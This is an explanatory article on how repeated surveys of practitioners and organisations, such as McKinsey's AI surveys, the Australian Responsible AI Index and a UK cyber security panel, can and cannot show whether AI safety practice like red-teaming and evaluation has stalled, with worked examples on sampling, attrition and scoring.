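# Repeated practitioner surveys as evidence on whether AI safety practice has stalled

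## What the surveys measure and what a stall would be

Consulting firms, governments and university researchers regularly survey the people who build, buy and oversee artificial intelligence. Many surveys include questions about safety practices, which are repeatable activities intended to find, reduce or disclose the risks of an AI system. Company surveys usually group these practices under "responsible AI" (RAI), a label that also covers fairness, transparency and accountability. Several surveys come out every year or two, so people use them to judge whether safety practice is spreading.

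The consulting firm McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2022* (December 2022), found that organisations had not substantially increased their reported mitigation of any AI-related risk since 2019. Whether that is a stall depends on what McKinsey asked, whom it asked, and which of at least four meanings of "stall" is used.

### The practices

An imaginary furniture retailer buys a model from an AI company and uses it for a website chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The retailer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the model. Four practices come up often in discussions of AI safety.

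- An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a system does, against stated criteria. Before each update, the retailer runs 500 old customer questions through the chatbot and counts the answers that get the refund policy wrong.
- Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the faults. Two employees spend an afternoon trying to talk the chatbot into giving out another customer's address.
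- A model card is a short published document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. The retailer posts a page with the chatbot's purpose, its error rate on the 500 questions and a warning not to rely on it for customs duties.
- Monitoring means watching the system after launch. Every week an employee reads a hundred randomly chosen conversations and logs the bad ones.

The big company surveys don't closely match this list. In its general AI survey, McKinsey shows respondents a set of risks, such as inaccuracy or privacy, and asks which ones their organisation is working to mitigate. The retailer could tick "inaccuracy" because of its 500-question test, or because a manager once told staff to double-check the chatbot's answers.

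The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), from the research firm Fifth Quadrant, comes closer because it surveys organisations on 45 specific practices, including several that concern testing, monitoring and documentation. None of the 45 items mentions red-teaming or model cards by name. The closest item to a model card covers publicly reporting a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. An item on safety risk assessments might include red-teaming at some companies but not at others. The index can therefore give a trend for documentation, but not for red-teaming.

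### Who answers

Practitioners here are people who build, test or run AI systems, including engineers, product managers and designers. They see different parts of the work. An engineer on the chatbot project knows whether the 500-question test exists and whether anyone ran it last month, but may not know what other teams do or whether the company has an AI policy. Product managers and designers see what shipped, what customers complained about and which checks the team dropped to meet a deadline.

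Executives know about budgets, policies and committees, but most of what they know about testing comes from other people. Governance staff, who work in risk, compliance, law or AI ethics, see the systems that teams send them for review and know much less about the rest.

Survey answers are harder to interpret when organisations buy their AI from vendors. In a Boston Consulting Group survey (BCG, 2023), 53% of organisations relied entirely on AI tools from other companies. The vendor may have done the most thorough testing of such tools, and an executive who answers "yes, we evaluate our AI" could sincerely mean the vendor's tests.

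The company surveys lean heavily towards senior people. In the 2025 Australian sample, a fifth of respondents were chief information or technology officers, and 5% were heads of AI governance, risk or ethics. McKinsey's general survey is open to all job levels, but most of its respondents are senior too. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranks of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs. About 72% were senior managers or above, and 13% were individual contributors, the group most likely to include someone who has run an eval.

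Academic researchers have mostly questioned the teams instead. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, accepted participants in any role on a team that builds machine-learning products. Before the survey, they tried to interview several people from the same team, because they expected people in different roles to give different accounts.

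The choice of respondent also determines whether a survey's percentages are shares of companies or of teams. Suppose the retailer has ten AI systems, each run by a different team, and tests two of the systems. Its chief technology officer can truthfully report that the company evaluates its AI, so a survey that asked only the officer would record full adoption. A survey that asked each team would record 20%, because only two of the ten would say yes.

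### Waves, cross-sections and panels

A wave is one round of a repeated survey. In a repeated cross-section, researchers survey a new sample in each wave. In a panel, they go back to the same people or organisations, so they can see which ones changed. Market researchers also use "online panel" for a pool of people from which they draw samples. Fifth Quadrant recruits for the Australian index through an online panel of that kind, but the index is not a panel survey.

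Not every new set of responses can be treated as another wave of the survey. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* covers nearly 250 organisations that completed an online self-assessment tool based on the index. Because these organisations chose to assess themselves, they may be more interested in responsible AI than the average company, or more worried about it. Comparing them with the sampled waves would mix that difference up with any change over time.

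Four company series have run for more than one wave. The Australian index began in 2021. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a briefing to the Australian industry minister, includes the 2022 results as an attachment, and Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) covers the next wave. McKinsey runs two series. Its general survey began in 2017 and has included questions on risk since 2019. A newer, smaller one covers only responsible AI, and its two waves appear in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* and *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). BCG runs the fourth series with the management journal MIT Sloan Management Review. BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research Highlights the Gap* (2022) announced the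 2022 survey, and BCG noted a year later that the two waves had reached different individuals.

Most academic surveys are run only once. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Leiden and Radboud universities, 2020) surveyed machine-learning teams about 29 engineering practices. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The Holstein survey is an exception, because Oldfield, at the London School of Economics, later repeated it to find out what had improved.

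| Survey | Who answers | Years | Sample size | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Responsible AI Index, Fifth Quadrant | AI strategy decision makers in organisations with 20 or more employees | 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025 | 416, 439, 413, 418 | Repeated cross-section from an online panel; new scoring from 2024 |
| General AI survey, McKinsey | All job levels, worldwide | 2017 to 2026; risk questions from 2019 | 1,492 (2022), 1,993 (2025), 1,719 (2026) | Repeated cross-section, weighted by countries' share of world GDP; 552 people answered in both 2025 and 2026 |
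| AI trust survey, McKinsey | People with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment (2026); leaders in roles from law to engineering (earlier wave) | 2025, 2026 | More than 750, about 500 | Repeated cross-section |
| BCG with MIT Sloan Management Review | Mainly executives, in organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | 2022, 2023 | 1,093, 1,240 | Repeated cross-section |
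| Holstein and colleagues, re-run by Oldfield | Any role on a machine-learning product team | 2018; rerun looks at change from 2019 to 2022 | 267 in the original | Anonymous survey spread through contacts and online groups; separate recruitment for the rerun |
| Leiden and Radboud, *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* | Machine-learning practitioners | 2020 | 313 | Single cross-section |
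| Pan and colleagues | Developers of AI agents | July to October 2025 | 306, of whom 86 had a system in production or pilot | Single cross-section, plus 20 case studies |

Recruitment matters as much as sample size. Pan and colleagues found respondents through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a meetup and social media, and they ask readers not to treat their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Holstein and colleagues emailed contacts at more than 40 companies and asked them to pass the survey on. These are sensible ways to find hard-to-reach people, and they can reveal problems that executives wouldn't think to mention. But a second survey that recruited through different contacts could give different percentages even if practice had not changed.

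Little other academic work measures change over time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of industry practice. Of these, 106 used interviews, the most common method, and only 28 used surveys. The review calls for more longitudinal research, which follows practice over time.

### Four meanings of "stalled"

A stall is a period in which adoption does not rise enough to matter. Anyone looking for one has to decide what should be rising and, preferably before seeing the results, how large a rise would matter.

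In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 use AI at the start, and 20 of those evaluate it. Two years later, 90 use AI and 30 of those evaluate it. The 30 consist of 24 of the original 50 users and 6 of the 40 new ones.

In its plainest sense, "stalled" means that the share of organisations with a practice is flat. Among all 100 companies, the share rose from 20% to 30%, but among companies that use AI, it fell from 40% to 33%. Testing for a stall requires at least two survey waves with the same question, comparable samples, the same base and enough respondents to detect a change large enough to matter.

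McKinsey asks about AI practices only if a respondent's organisation uses AI, and those respondents were 744 of 1,492 in 2022 but 1,521 of 1,719 in 2026. If 40% of them had reported a given practice in both years, the published figure would not have changed, but the share of all respondents reporting it would have risen from about 20% to about 35%. The Australian index has had a smaller shift of this kind. Its 2022 sample included organisations that only planned to adopt AI within a year, while the 2024 and 2025 samples were limited to those already using or deploying it.

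A practice can also spread but stay shallow. All 30 companies in the example might each evaluate only one system, once. A yes-or-no question put to an executive would not detect this. Surveys would need to measure how many of a company's systems go through the test, how often, and whether a bad result ever delays a launch. The company surveys partly address this. In 2022 BCG reported how many of the organisations with a responsible AI programme had implemented it only on a limited scale, and McKinsey's trust survey sorts organisations into four levels of maturity. Both rely on respondents' own accounts of the whole organisation. Pan and colleagues focused on individual deployed systems, which is closer to the right unit, but they have run only one wave so far.

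Some people use "stall" to mean that safety practice is growing more slowly than AI use. In the example, the number of companies that evaluate their systems rose by half while the number that use AI rose by 80%, so both safety practice and the number of companies with untested systems grew. This kind of stall may matter most to anyone worried about total harm. Measuring it requires a second data series, on AI use, with a stable definition and drawn from the same population.

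A consistent series on AI use is hard to find. McKinsey's figure for organisations using AI was 20% in 2017, 58% in 2019, 50% in 2022 and 88% in 2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*, and Tinkoff and colleagues put it at 89% in 2026. McKinsey changed its definition of AI use in 2018, 2020 and 2025. Between 2019 and 2022, the years covered by its finding on risk mitigation, the share of organisations using AI fell. The average number of AI capabilities each of those organisations used rose from 2.3 to 3.8, but McKinsey was also adding capabilities to the questionnaire during that time. Whether safety practice lagged behind AI use in those years therefore depends a good deal on how AI use is measured.

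The last meaning is that the same organisations have stopped making progress. In the example they haven't, since evaluation among the original 50 users rose from 40% to 48%. The share among all AI users fell because 40 newcomers with little safety practice had joined the count. Statisticians call this a composition effect, which is a change in an average caused by a change in which organisations are included rather than in what any of them does.

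Only a panel of organisations can test this claim directly, and none of the surveys in the table is one. The closest thing is the group of 552 people who answered McKinsey's general survey in both 2025 and 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues mention them in a footnote to their findings on head count, as a check on the comparison between the two years. But anyone who changed jobs between the two surveys would have described a different employer the second time.

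## Following the same organisations or drawing a new sample

McKinsey, BCG and Fifth Quadrant draw a largely new sample for each wave of their AI surveys. Comparing two waves therefore gives only the net change, which is the number of organisations that took up a practice minus the number that dropped it. A panel, which surveys the same organisations in each wave, would give both numbers separately.

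### What the totals hide

Suppose 60 of 200 firms red-team their AI systems when researchers first survey them, and the count is again 60 two years later. Even a perfect repeated cross-section would show 30% both times, and someone would probably conclude that red-teaming had stalled.

Perhaps the same 60 firms carried on and nobody else began:

| | Red-teams in wave two | Does not in wave two | Total |
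|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed in wave one | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Did not in wave one | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Or perhaps 25 firms stopped and 25 others started:

| | Red-teams in wave two | Does not in wave two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed in wave one | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Did not in wave one | 25 | 115 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

These are transition tables. A repeated cross-section gives only the totals, which are the same in both tables and are consistent with any number of organisations from 0 to 60 having stopped.

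The remedies differ a lot. If the same 60 firms kept red-teaming, the problem is getting the other 140 to start. They may not know how, or no customer or regulator may have asked them to. Training, shared tools or a legal duty to test before launch could help, but money spent on helping the 60 firms continue would not.

If 25 of the 60 firms stopped red-teaming, enough firms are taking it up but too many aren't continuing. Perhaps the one engineer who ran the exercises left, or the firm only wanted them for a big launch. A standing budget, or a duty to repeat the test at each major update, would then do more good than another awareness campaign. Halving the number of firms that stop would add about 12 red-teaming firms in one wave. Also, 85 of the 200 firms red-teamed in at least one of the two waves, so it would be wrong to say that 70% have never tried it.

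The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, a repeated cross-section from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that the share of small firms that had carried out a cyber security risk assessment had fallen from 48% to 41%. Because the survey draws a new sample each time, those figures don't show how many firms gave up the practice or how many took it up in the meantime.

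### The UK cyber security panel

DSIT also runs the closest model for a panel on AI safety practice, a panel on cyber security. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport began it in 2021, before DSIT existed. Interviews take place yearly with medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees), larger businesses, and charities with incomes of at least £1 million. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) gives the results of the fifth wave, for which the research company Ipsos interviewed 521 businesses and 273 charities in the summer of 2025. Interviewers ask for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. Many of the questions have obvious counterparts in AI safety, such as whether the organisation has audited its systems, monitored them, planned for incidents or assessed the risks that its suppliers bring.

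The survey, read as a repeated cross-section, shows that some practices became more common and others did not. The share of businesses that said they adhere to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic security controls, rose from 14% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. The share with a board member who oversees cyber risk rose from 50% to 67%. The share that formally assessed suppliers stayed under a third between the last two waves.

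For the panel analysis, DSIT pooled the 1,292 organisations that had given at least two interviews and compared each one's first interview with its second, a year later. The table gives the results for six practices. The balancing shares are calculated from DSIT's figures.

| Practice | Started | Stopped | Share at which starts and stops balance | Share in 2025, businesses and charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
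| Assessing or managing supplier risks | 16% | 37% | 30% | 28%, 26% |
| Investing in threat intelligence | 21% | 37% | 36% | 44%, 33% |
| Vulnerability audit | 34% | 27% | 56% | 60%, 49% |
| Incident response plan | 33% | 17% | 66% | 69%, 60% |
| Security monitoring tools | 40% | 19% | 68% | 67%, 56% |
| Cyber risk assessment | 44% | 17% | 72% | 71%, 70% |

DSIT divides the "started" figure by the "stopped" figure and treats a result below 1 as a sign of decline. For supplier assessment the ratio is 0.43, and DSIT concludes that medium-sized businesses and charities became less likely to assess their suppliers. That doesn't follow, because the two percentages almost certainly have different bases. DSIT gives a loss of 39% for Cyber Essentials, yet no more than 23% of businesses or charities adhered to it in any of the first four waves. The 39% must therefore be a share of the organisations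 that had the practice to begin with, and the "started" figure must be a share of those that didn't.

The stop rate is a share of the organisations that have a practice, and the start rate is a share of those that don't, so equal rates cancel out only if half of all organisations have the practice. Suppose 60 of 200 organisations assess their suppliers. A 37% loss removes 22 of the 60, a 16% gain adds 22 of the other 140, and the total stays at 60. Starts and stops balance when the share with the practice equals the start rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For supplier assessment that is 16 ÷ (16 + 37), or 30%, which is close to the share in the cross-sections. For threat intelligence the rates balance at 36%, exactly the share of businesses that reported the practice in wave four, though DSIT calls these figures counterintuitive because the stop rate was higher than the start rate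 while the overall share rose.

So supplier assessment looks much like the example of the imaginary firms, where 25 stopped and 25 started. The total was roughly flat, but more than a third of the organisations that had assessed their suppliers reported a year later that they hadn't done so in the past 12 months.

Some of that turnover probably isn't real. An organisation that reviews its suppliers every two years would alternate between yes and no without changing its policy. Mistaken answers also create false turnover. If none of the 200 firms changed anything but 5% of answers in each wave were wrong at random, about 10 firms would seem to have stopped and about 10 to have started. But mistakes are unlikely to explain a loss of 37%. Answers about cyber insurance were more consistent, even though 34% of businesses in the first wave couldn't say what cover they had. Of the organisations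 with some form of cyber insurance at their first interview, 90% still reported having it at their second.

A panel can also show what came before a change. DSIT finds higher ratios among organisations that reported a cyber incident with real consequences in their first interview. For supplier assessment, the ratio was 0.63 in that group and 0.2 among organisations with no incident. DSIT infers that organisations mostly improve in reaction to harm. The ratio is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. A group in which a practice was always more common would have a higher ratio even if nothing had changed. Organisations with better monitoring also notice more incidents. Separate start rates for the two groups would be a much better test.

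Pooling also makes recent changes hard to see. Just over half of the 1,292 organisations contributed a comparison between 2021 and 2022, but only 28% contributed one between 2024 and 2025. For example, the rise in threat intelligence from 36% to 44% of businesses in the last wave barely shows in the pooled rates.

### Organisations that drop out

Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, is the most familiar problem with panels. Take the 200 firms again, and suppose this time that no firm changes anything. Of the 60 that red-team, 48 return for the second wave. The other 140 have nothing to report and are less keen to take part, so only 72 return. Red-teaming firms now make up 48 of 120, or 40%, and anyone who compares this with the original 30% will wrongly report a rise.

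Researchers can easily find the mistake because they already have the returning firms' earlier answers. The same 120 firms were also at 40% in wave one. Comparing returning firms only with their own earlier answers removes the false rise, but these firms still do more red-teaming than firms in general.

Weighting can correct for this uneven dropout. Each returning firm also represents similar firms that left, so each red-teaming firm gets a weight of 60 ÷ 48, or 1.25, and each of the others gets 140 ÷ 72, or about 1.94. The weighted share of red-teaming firms is then 30% again.

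However, weighting can only correct for what researchers learned before a firm left. Suppose the 12 red-teaming firms that didn't return had all scrapped their programmes, and their managers didn't want to discuss it. The true share would have fallen to 48 of 200, or 24%, but the weighted share would still be 30%. This matters especially in a study of stalling, because the firms that have gone backwards have the most reason to avoid the next interview.

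The cyber security panel loses many organisations between waves. Ipsos interviewed 1,222 organisations in wave four, and 1,046 agreed to be contacted again. Of these, 556 took part in wave five, which is 53% of those who agreed and 45% of everyone interviewed. Of the 1,741 organisations in the first wave, 96 have taken part in all five waves. DSIT's technical annex lists a "retention rate" of 88% for wave five, but that is the share of respondents who agreed to further contact, and nobody yet knows how many of them will take part again.

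In DSIT's model of which organisations dropped out of its survey, those that adhered to Cyber Essentials were less likely to leave, as were those that had suffered an incident with consequences. Those whose respondent didn't know whether a business continuity plan covered cyber security were more likely to leave. These results are a reason to assume that organisations which decline to take part approach cyber security differently, although DSIT writes that it has no reason to assume this. For a medium-sized business that joined in 2021, had no incidents and had a continuity plan that covered cyber security, the model implies a 43% chance of returning if it adhered to Cyber Essentials and 36% if it didn't. The difference is in the same direction as in the red-teaming example but much smaller. If 20% of such businesses adhered, adherents would make up about 23% of those that came back.

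In the panel analysis, DSIT corrects for these differences with weights built from the model. The correction is large, with some returning organisations counting as almost six organisations each.

Researchers also top up a panel with newly drawn members, known as a refreshment sample, who supplied 238 of the 794 interviews in wave five. These members help keep each year's cross-section representative. They also serve as a comparison group, since a gap between new and returning organisations in the same wave suggests that attrition or repeated questioning has distorted the panel. The comparison is rough because the newcomers are a select group too. Only 9% of newly approached businesses took part, after adjustment for unusable contacts.

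Almost all of the new interviews were with businesses. Of the 273 charities in wave five, 264 were returning members, and DSIT doesn't weight the charity cross-section. The reported rise in charities adhering to Cyber Essentials, from 19% to 28% in a year, therefore compares a full sample with a group made up mostly of the half that stayed in the survey. If charities adhering to Cyber Essentials stayed at the rates in DSIT's model, their retention alone would account for about two of the nine points, leaving a rise of about seven.

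Outside records avoid this problem because nobody has to agree to an interview. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates for the year to June 2026, up from 59,090 for the year to March. These figures count certificates, whereas the panel question is about adherence, so they can be used to check the direction of the trend but not its exact size.

### Changes caused by the survey itself

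Panel conditioning is a change in what people do, or in how they answer, caused by taking part in earlier waves. A product manager who has never heard of red-teaming might say in the first wave that her firm does it, thinking of ordinary bug testing. If she looks the term up before the second wave and answers no, the firm appears to have stopped red-teaming. The first interview might instead embarrass her into organising a session, in which case the practice has really spread, but only among firms in the panel.

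Respondents can also learn how a questionnaire works. In the cyber security survey, people who say they have assessed supplier risks get up to five further questions about how they did it. Someone on their third 25-minute interview may remember this and say no to skip them. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would make organisations appear to have stopped assessing supplier risks, which is the pattern the panel shows.

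Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argued that social scientists should worry more about this than they do. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* is more reassuring for questions about practice. It compared 981 experienced panel members with 2,809 newcomers on nine questions of different types, and found conditioning only in questions that tested knowledge, not in those about attitudes or actual behaviour. That fits the example of the product manager, whose error came from not knowing a term. A question such as "Do you red-team?" is partly a knowledge question for anyone new to the term, so a panel survey on AI safety would do better to describe the activity than to name it.

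Kraemer, Silber and colleagues write in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* that research has so far not shown clearly when conditioning occurs or how it works. Most of this research is on people who answer for themselves. An executive who answers for a company of 5,000 people may be easier to condition, because the answer involves more guesswork, or harder, because one interview won't change what 5,000 people do.

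Comparing old and new panel members can't fully isolate conditioning, because the old members are also the ones who chose to stay. Random assignment avoids this problem. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned seven-eighths of an established panel to extra weekly surveys for 16 weeks, while the rest stayed on their usual survey every other month. Because assignment was random, a systematic difference in later answers suggests that the surveys caused it, provided the extra work didn't also drive people out. An AI panel could do something similar by not surveying a random quarter of its firms for one wave and comparing them with the others afterwards.

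### New people and new firms

A firm can stay in a panel while its respondent changes. In the cyber security survey, if last year's respondent isn't available, the interviewer asks for the senior person now responsible. The new respondent may define an audit more strictly, or may not know about one that a predecessor commissioned. The firm would then move from "yes" to "no" in the transition table, even if its practice hadn't changed.

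Researchers can find out how much a change of respondent matters by recording who answered each time. If apparent stopping is far more common among firms with a new respondent, much of it probably reflects a change of view rather than of practice. A new manager may also have cancelled the programme, so a few follow-up calls are worth the money. Interviewing two people at each firm helps, as does reminding the respondent of last year's answer and asking what changed, though a busy respondent may simply agree that nothing has.

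Some studies follow people instead of firms, as with McKinsey's 552 repeat respondents and the participants in Vaast's repeat interviews. This doesn't solve the problem for claims about firms, because people change employers.

A panel that began in 2022 contains no company founded since then, and it includes companies that started using AI later only if the researchers recruited non-users from the start. Because AI is growing so fast, the panel soon represents a shrinking and unusually experienced part of the population. Researchers can still use it to tell whether the same organisations have stopped making progress, but not to estimate what share of current AI users have a practice. If newcomers do less testing, the panel will make the field look safer than it is.

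Researchers can detect the problem by comparing the age, size and industry of panel firms with an up-to-date business register, and fix it by drawing refreshment samples from that register. This is harder for AI than for cyber security because no register lists the firms that use AI, so researchers have to contact many businesses to find them. They also need a rule for firms that no longer qualify. DSIT kept 25 businesses that had shrunk below 50 employees and counted them as medium-sized.

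A rotating panel replaces part of its sample on a schedule, as many national labour-force surveys do. Each firm might stay for three waves, with a new group replacing a third of the sample every time. In any wave, a third of the firms are then answering for the first time, a third for the second and a third for the last. Researchers can compare these groups to look for conditioning, new firms keep coming in, and no firm has to answer the same questions for a decade. But no firm's history runs longer than three waves, so if a company dropped red-teaming and resumed it four years later, the survey would not record the return. The UK cyber security panel adds new organisations but lets existing ones stay for as long as they are willing.

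### A panel of machine-learning researchers

AI research has at least one panel, though it covers forecasts, not safety practice. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey about when machines would outperform people (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 usable pairs of answers. The question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

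Among those 49 people, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of reaching that point moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample of conference authors gave a forecast of 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. Someone who saw only the panel might conclude that researchers had grown more sceptical, although the cross-sections show almost no change.

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant shift in the panel, though with 49 people only a very large shift would have been convincing. The result also depended on how they asked the question. Some people gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities. When the team tested the two groups separately, only the group that gave probabilities showed a significant change.

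The cross-sections also had a weakness, because the team changed the definition for the new sample. Respondents in that sample forecast when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. Panel members got the 2016 definition again, so their answers, unlike the new sample's, were comparable over time.

There are also signs of selective attrition. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 29% of those who didn't reply and 14% of those who did, and in both surveys this group tended to give earlier dates. Their lower response rate may help explain why the panel's starting forecast was 2062, while the full 2016 sample's was 2058. It can't explain the panel's later move to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both forecasts. The evidence of selective attrition is also weak, because no demographic trait predicted who replied once the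 team considered all the traits together.

A panel on AI safety practice would need to start much larger. If Fifth Quadrant went back to the 418 organisations in its 2025 Australian sample and retained them at the same rate as the last cyber security wave, about 190 would return. If 30% of those had a given practice in 2025, the estimate of how many had stopped it would be based on 57 organisations. Researchers would need to start with nearly 1,000 organisations to have 200 that answered three waves in a row. For five waves, they would need about 3,600 if organisations stayed at the same rate as the UK panel's original members.

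## Wording and scoring questions so that years can be compared

Researchers could survey the same firms for years and still learn little about trends in safety practice if the questions or scoring changed. New wording, a longer list of practices or a different scoring rule can make scores rise, fall or level off even if every firm carries on as before.

### From a practice to a question

A furniture retailer where two employees once spent an afternoon attacking the chatbot can truthfully answer yes to "Do you red-team your AI systems?" So can a bank with a team that attacks every new version of every model it runs.

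A better item describes the activity and offers a ladder of answers. It could ask whether the organisation's own staff, or people it hired, have deliberately tried to make one of its AI systems fail or cause harm. That wording rules out answers based on a vendor's tests. Each rung of the ladder then demands more than the one below. Here are invented results for 100 firms in two waves:

| What counts as red-teaming | Firms in wave one | Firms in wave two |
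|---|---|---|
| Ever, on any system | 60 | 60 |
| Ever, on the main system | 40 | 42 |
| On the main system before each release | 15 | 30 |
| Before each release, with every finding tracked to a fix | 5 | 18 |

The share of firms that red-team has stalled at 60% by the loosest definition, but it has doubled if only firms that test before each release count. The retailer, whose main system is the chatbot, counts as an adopter if one exercise is enough, but not if the survey requires one before each release.

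Asking whether a firm has "ever" red-teamed is a poor basis for a trend, because a firm that did it once in 2022 and then stopped can still answer yes every year. Adding "in the past 12 months" fixes this. Asking whether a firm red-teams "before each release" is hard to compare across firms, because one that updates its chatbot once a year needs a single exercise to meet the standard, while one that updates weekly needs 52. A follow-up question about the number of releases would help. Each level of the scoring scale should also require all the levels below it. Otherwise, a firm that ran a single exercise could get the top score just for tracking the findings and fixing every fault.

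Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) used a scale of this kind in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. They surveyed senior leaders at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and asked how far each organisation had implemented a list of measures that included red-teaming. A measure scored 100 points if it was "fully operationalized" and zero otherwise. The average score was about 35. This scoring makes it harder for a firm to score well on an afternoon's work, but it gives no credit to a firm that goes from no red-teaming to occasional red-teaming. Publishing the share of firms at each level would show that kind of progress.

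For company-wide processes, Reuel and colleagues instead gave partial credit on a five-step scale from 0 to 100. A monitoring plan that a firm has defined or is still rolling out earns 50 points, and a risk management framework at the same stage earns 75. They found that 9% of organisations reached the top level for processes but only 0.8% did for measures, which they interpreted as a gap between planning and execution. Such a gap may well exist, but the scoring exaggerates it because only processes earn points when half-finished.

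### A share of which firms?

In its 2025 survey, Fifth Quadrant asked 259 organisations that use generative AI whether they monitor and evaluate those systems, and 47% said yes. That is about 29% of the full sample of 418 organisations, all of which were using or introducing AI. If only half of Australian organisations of this size were using or introducing AI, the figure for all of them would be about 15%. Any of these percentages could be tracked over time, but a chart that switched from one to another would show a large change even if practice had stayed the same.

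Sometimes a question's wording implies that it applies to only some respondents, but the published percentage is based on all of them. In the Australian sample, 21% of organisations had checked a vendor's performance claims, the lowest figure for any practice. But the question is about third-party models, and only 67% of the organisations used AI systems built by vendors. Among those, the share that had checked could be as high as 31%.

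In the same report, Tinkoff and colleagues give figures on the use of AI agents that cover the whole sample, including organisations that don't use AI, and figures on risk mitigation that cover AI users only. A reader has to convert one set to the other's base before comparing them.

The way "don't know" answers are counted also affects the results. If 40 executives say yes, 40 say no and 20 don't know, the share saying yes is 40% with the "don't know" answers included and 50% without them. A company that appoints better-informed respondents in the next wave could change the figure without testing anything new.

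The denominator can even change within a single firm. Reuel and colleagues asked about measures only for risks that the respondent had called relevant. Suppose a firm recognises two risks, which come with ten measures, and has four fully in place. It scores 40. A year later it has added a fifth measure and recognised another risk, which comes with five measures it hasn't started. It now scores 33 (5 of 15), although it does more than before and understands its risks better. Reuel and colleagues found that organisations with more relevant risks scored lower. They suggest that more risk makes mitigation harder, but firms that mark a newly noticed risk as relevant before acting on it would produce the same pattern.

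### How the Australian index turns answers into a score

The Australian index gives a firm 2 points for each practice it has implemented, 1 point for each practice it plans to implement in the next 12 months, and 0 otherwise. Fifth Quadrant sorts the 45 practices into five dimensions: accountability (13 practices), safety (11), transparency (8), fairness (7) and explainability (6). It then rescales each dimension to 20 points, so that the total is out of 100. For each dimension the formula is:

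score = 20 × (practices done + ½ × practices planned) ÷ practices in the dimension

A firm that plans every practice but has carried out none gets 10 points in each dimension, or 50 in total. The index sorts firms into four segments: Emerging (0 to 24), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) and Leading (70 to 100). This firm is therefore classed as "Implementing", which Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively embedding responsible AI with solid frameworks".

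Counting plans can also rank a firm above one that has done more. A firm that has done 40% of the practices in each dimension and plans to do the rest scores 40 + 30 = 70 and counts as Leading, while a firm that has done 65% and plans no more scores 65 and does not count as Leading.

A firm with nothing but plans would be unusual. Organisations in the Implementing segment had done 18 or 19 of the 45 practices on average, or about 41% of the list. Their average score was 57, so roughly 16 points came from plans. Without those points, the average Implementing organisation would drop into Developing.

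For 2024, Fifth Quadrant published the shares of organisations that had done, planned or not planned each practice. Based on these shares, about 33 points of the mean score of 44 came from practices done and 11 from practices planned.

The published figures give little support for awarding half credit for a plan, which might be reasonable if organisations carried out about half their plans within a year. In spring 2024, the average organisation had done 12.0 of the 38 listed practices and planned another 8.0 within 12 months. A year later, all 38 were still on the list, some slightly reworded, and the new sample had done an average of 12.1 of them. If organisations had kept up their existing practices and carried out half their plans, the average would have been about 16. The second sample consisted largely of different organisations, some of them new to AI, so this comparison can't show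 how many organisations carried out their plans, but a plan looks like a weak guide to what organisations will be doing a year later.

A better score would count only the practices that firms already carry out. With the same five dimensions and no points for plans, the score on the 38 shared practices is 33 in both years, and the firm with nothing but plans gets 0. A plain count, such as "12 of 38", would be simpler. It would also avoid an odd effect of weighting the dimensions equally, which makes a practice in the short explainability list worth 3.3 points and one in the long accountability list only 1.5. Plans are still worth publishing as a separate figure that people can check against the next wave.

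### Breaks in the Australian series

The Australian index has had two breaks in series, which are changes in method that make earlier and later figures hard to compare.

Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* explains that three-quarters of the score in the 2021 and 2022 waves came from respondents' ratings of their own organisation on 16 statements. The rest came from a count of how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken, which was meant to correct for overrating but carried too little weight to do so. Between the two waves, all 13 actions became less common and the average number per organisation fell from 3.8 to 3.0, yet the mean score rose from 61.6 to 62.1.

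Fifth Quadrant replaced this method in 2024, so the drop from 62 to 44 between the 2022 and 2024 waves can't show whether practice changed. The segment names aren't comparable either, because "Developing" meant a score of 65 to 79 in 2022 and has meant 25 to 49 since 2024. Fifth Quadrant didn't rescore the older waves, and it warned that most of the 2024 data couldn't be tracked to earlier years.

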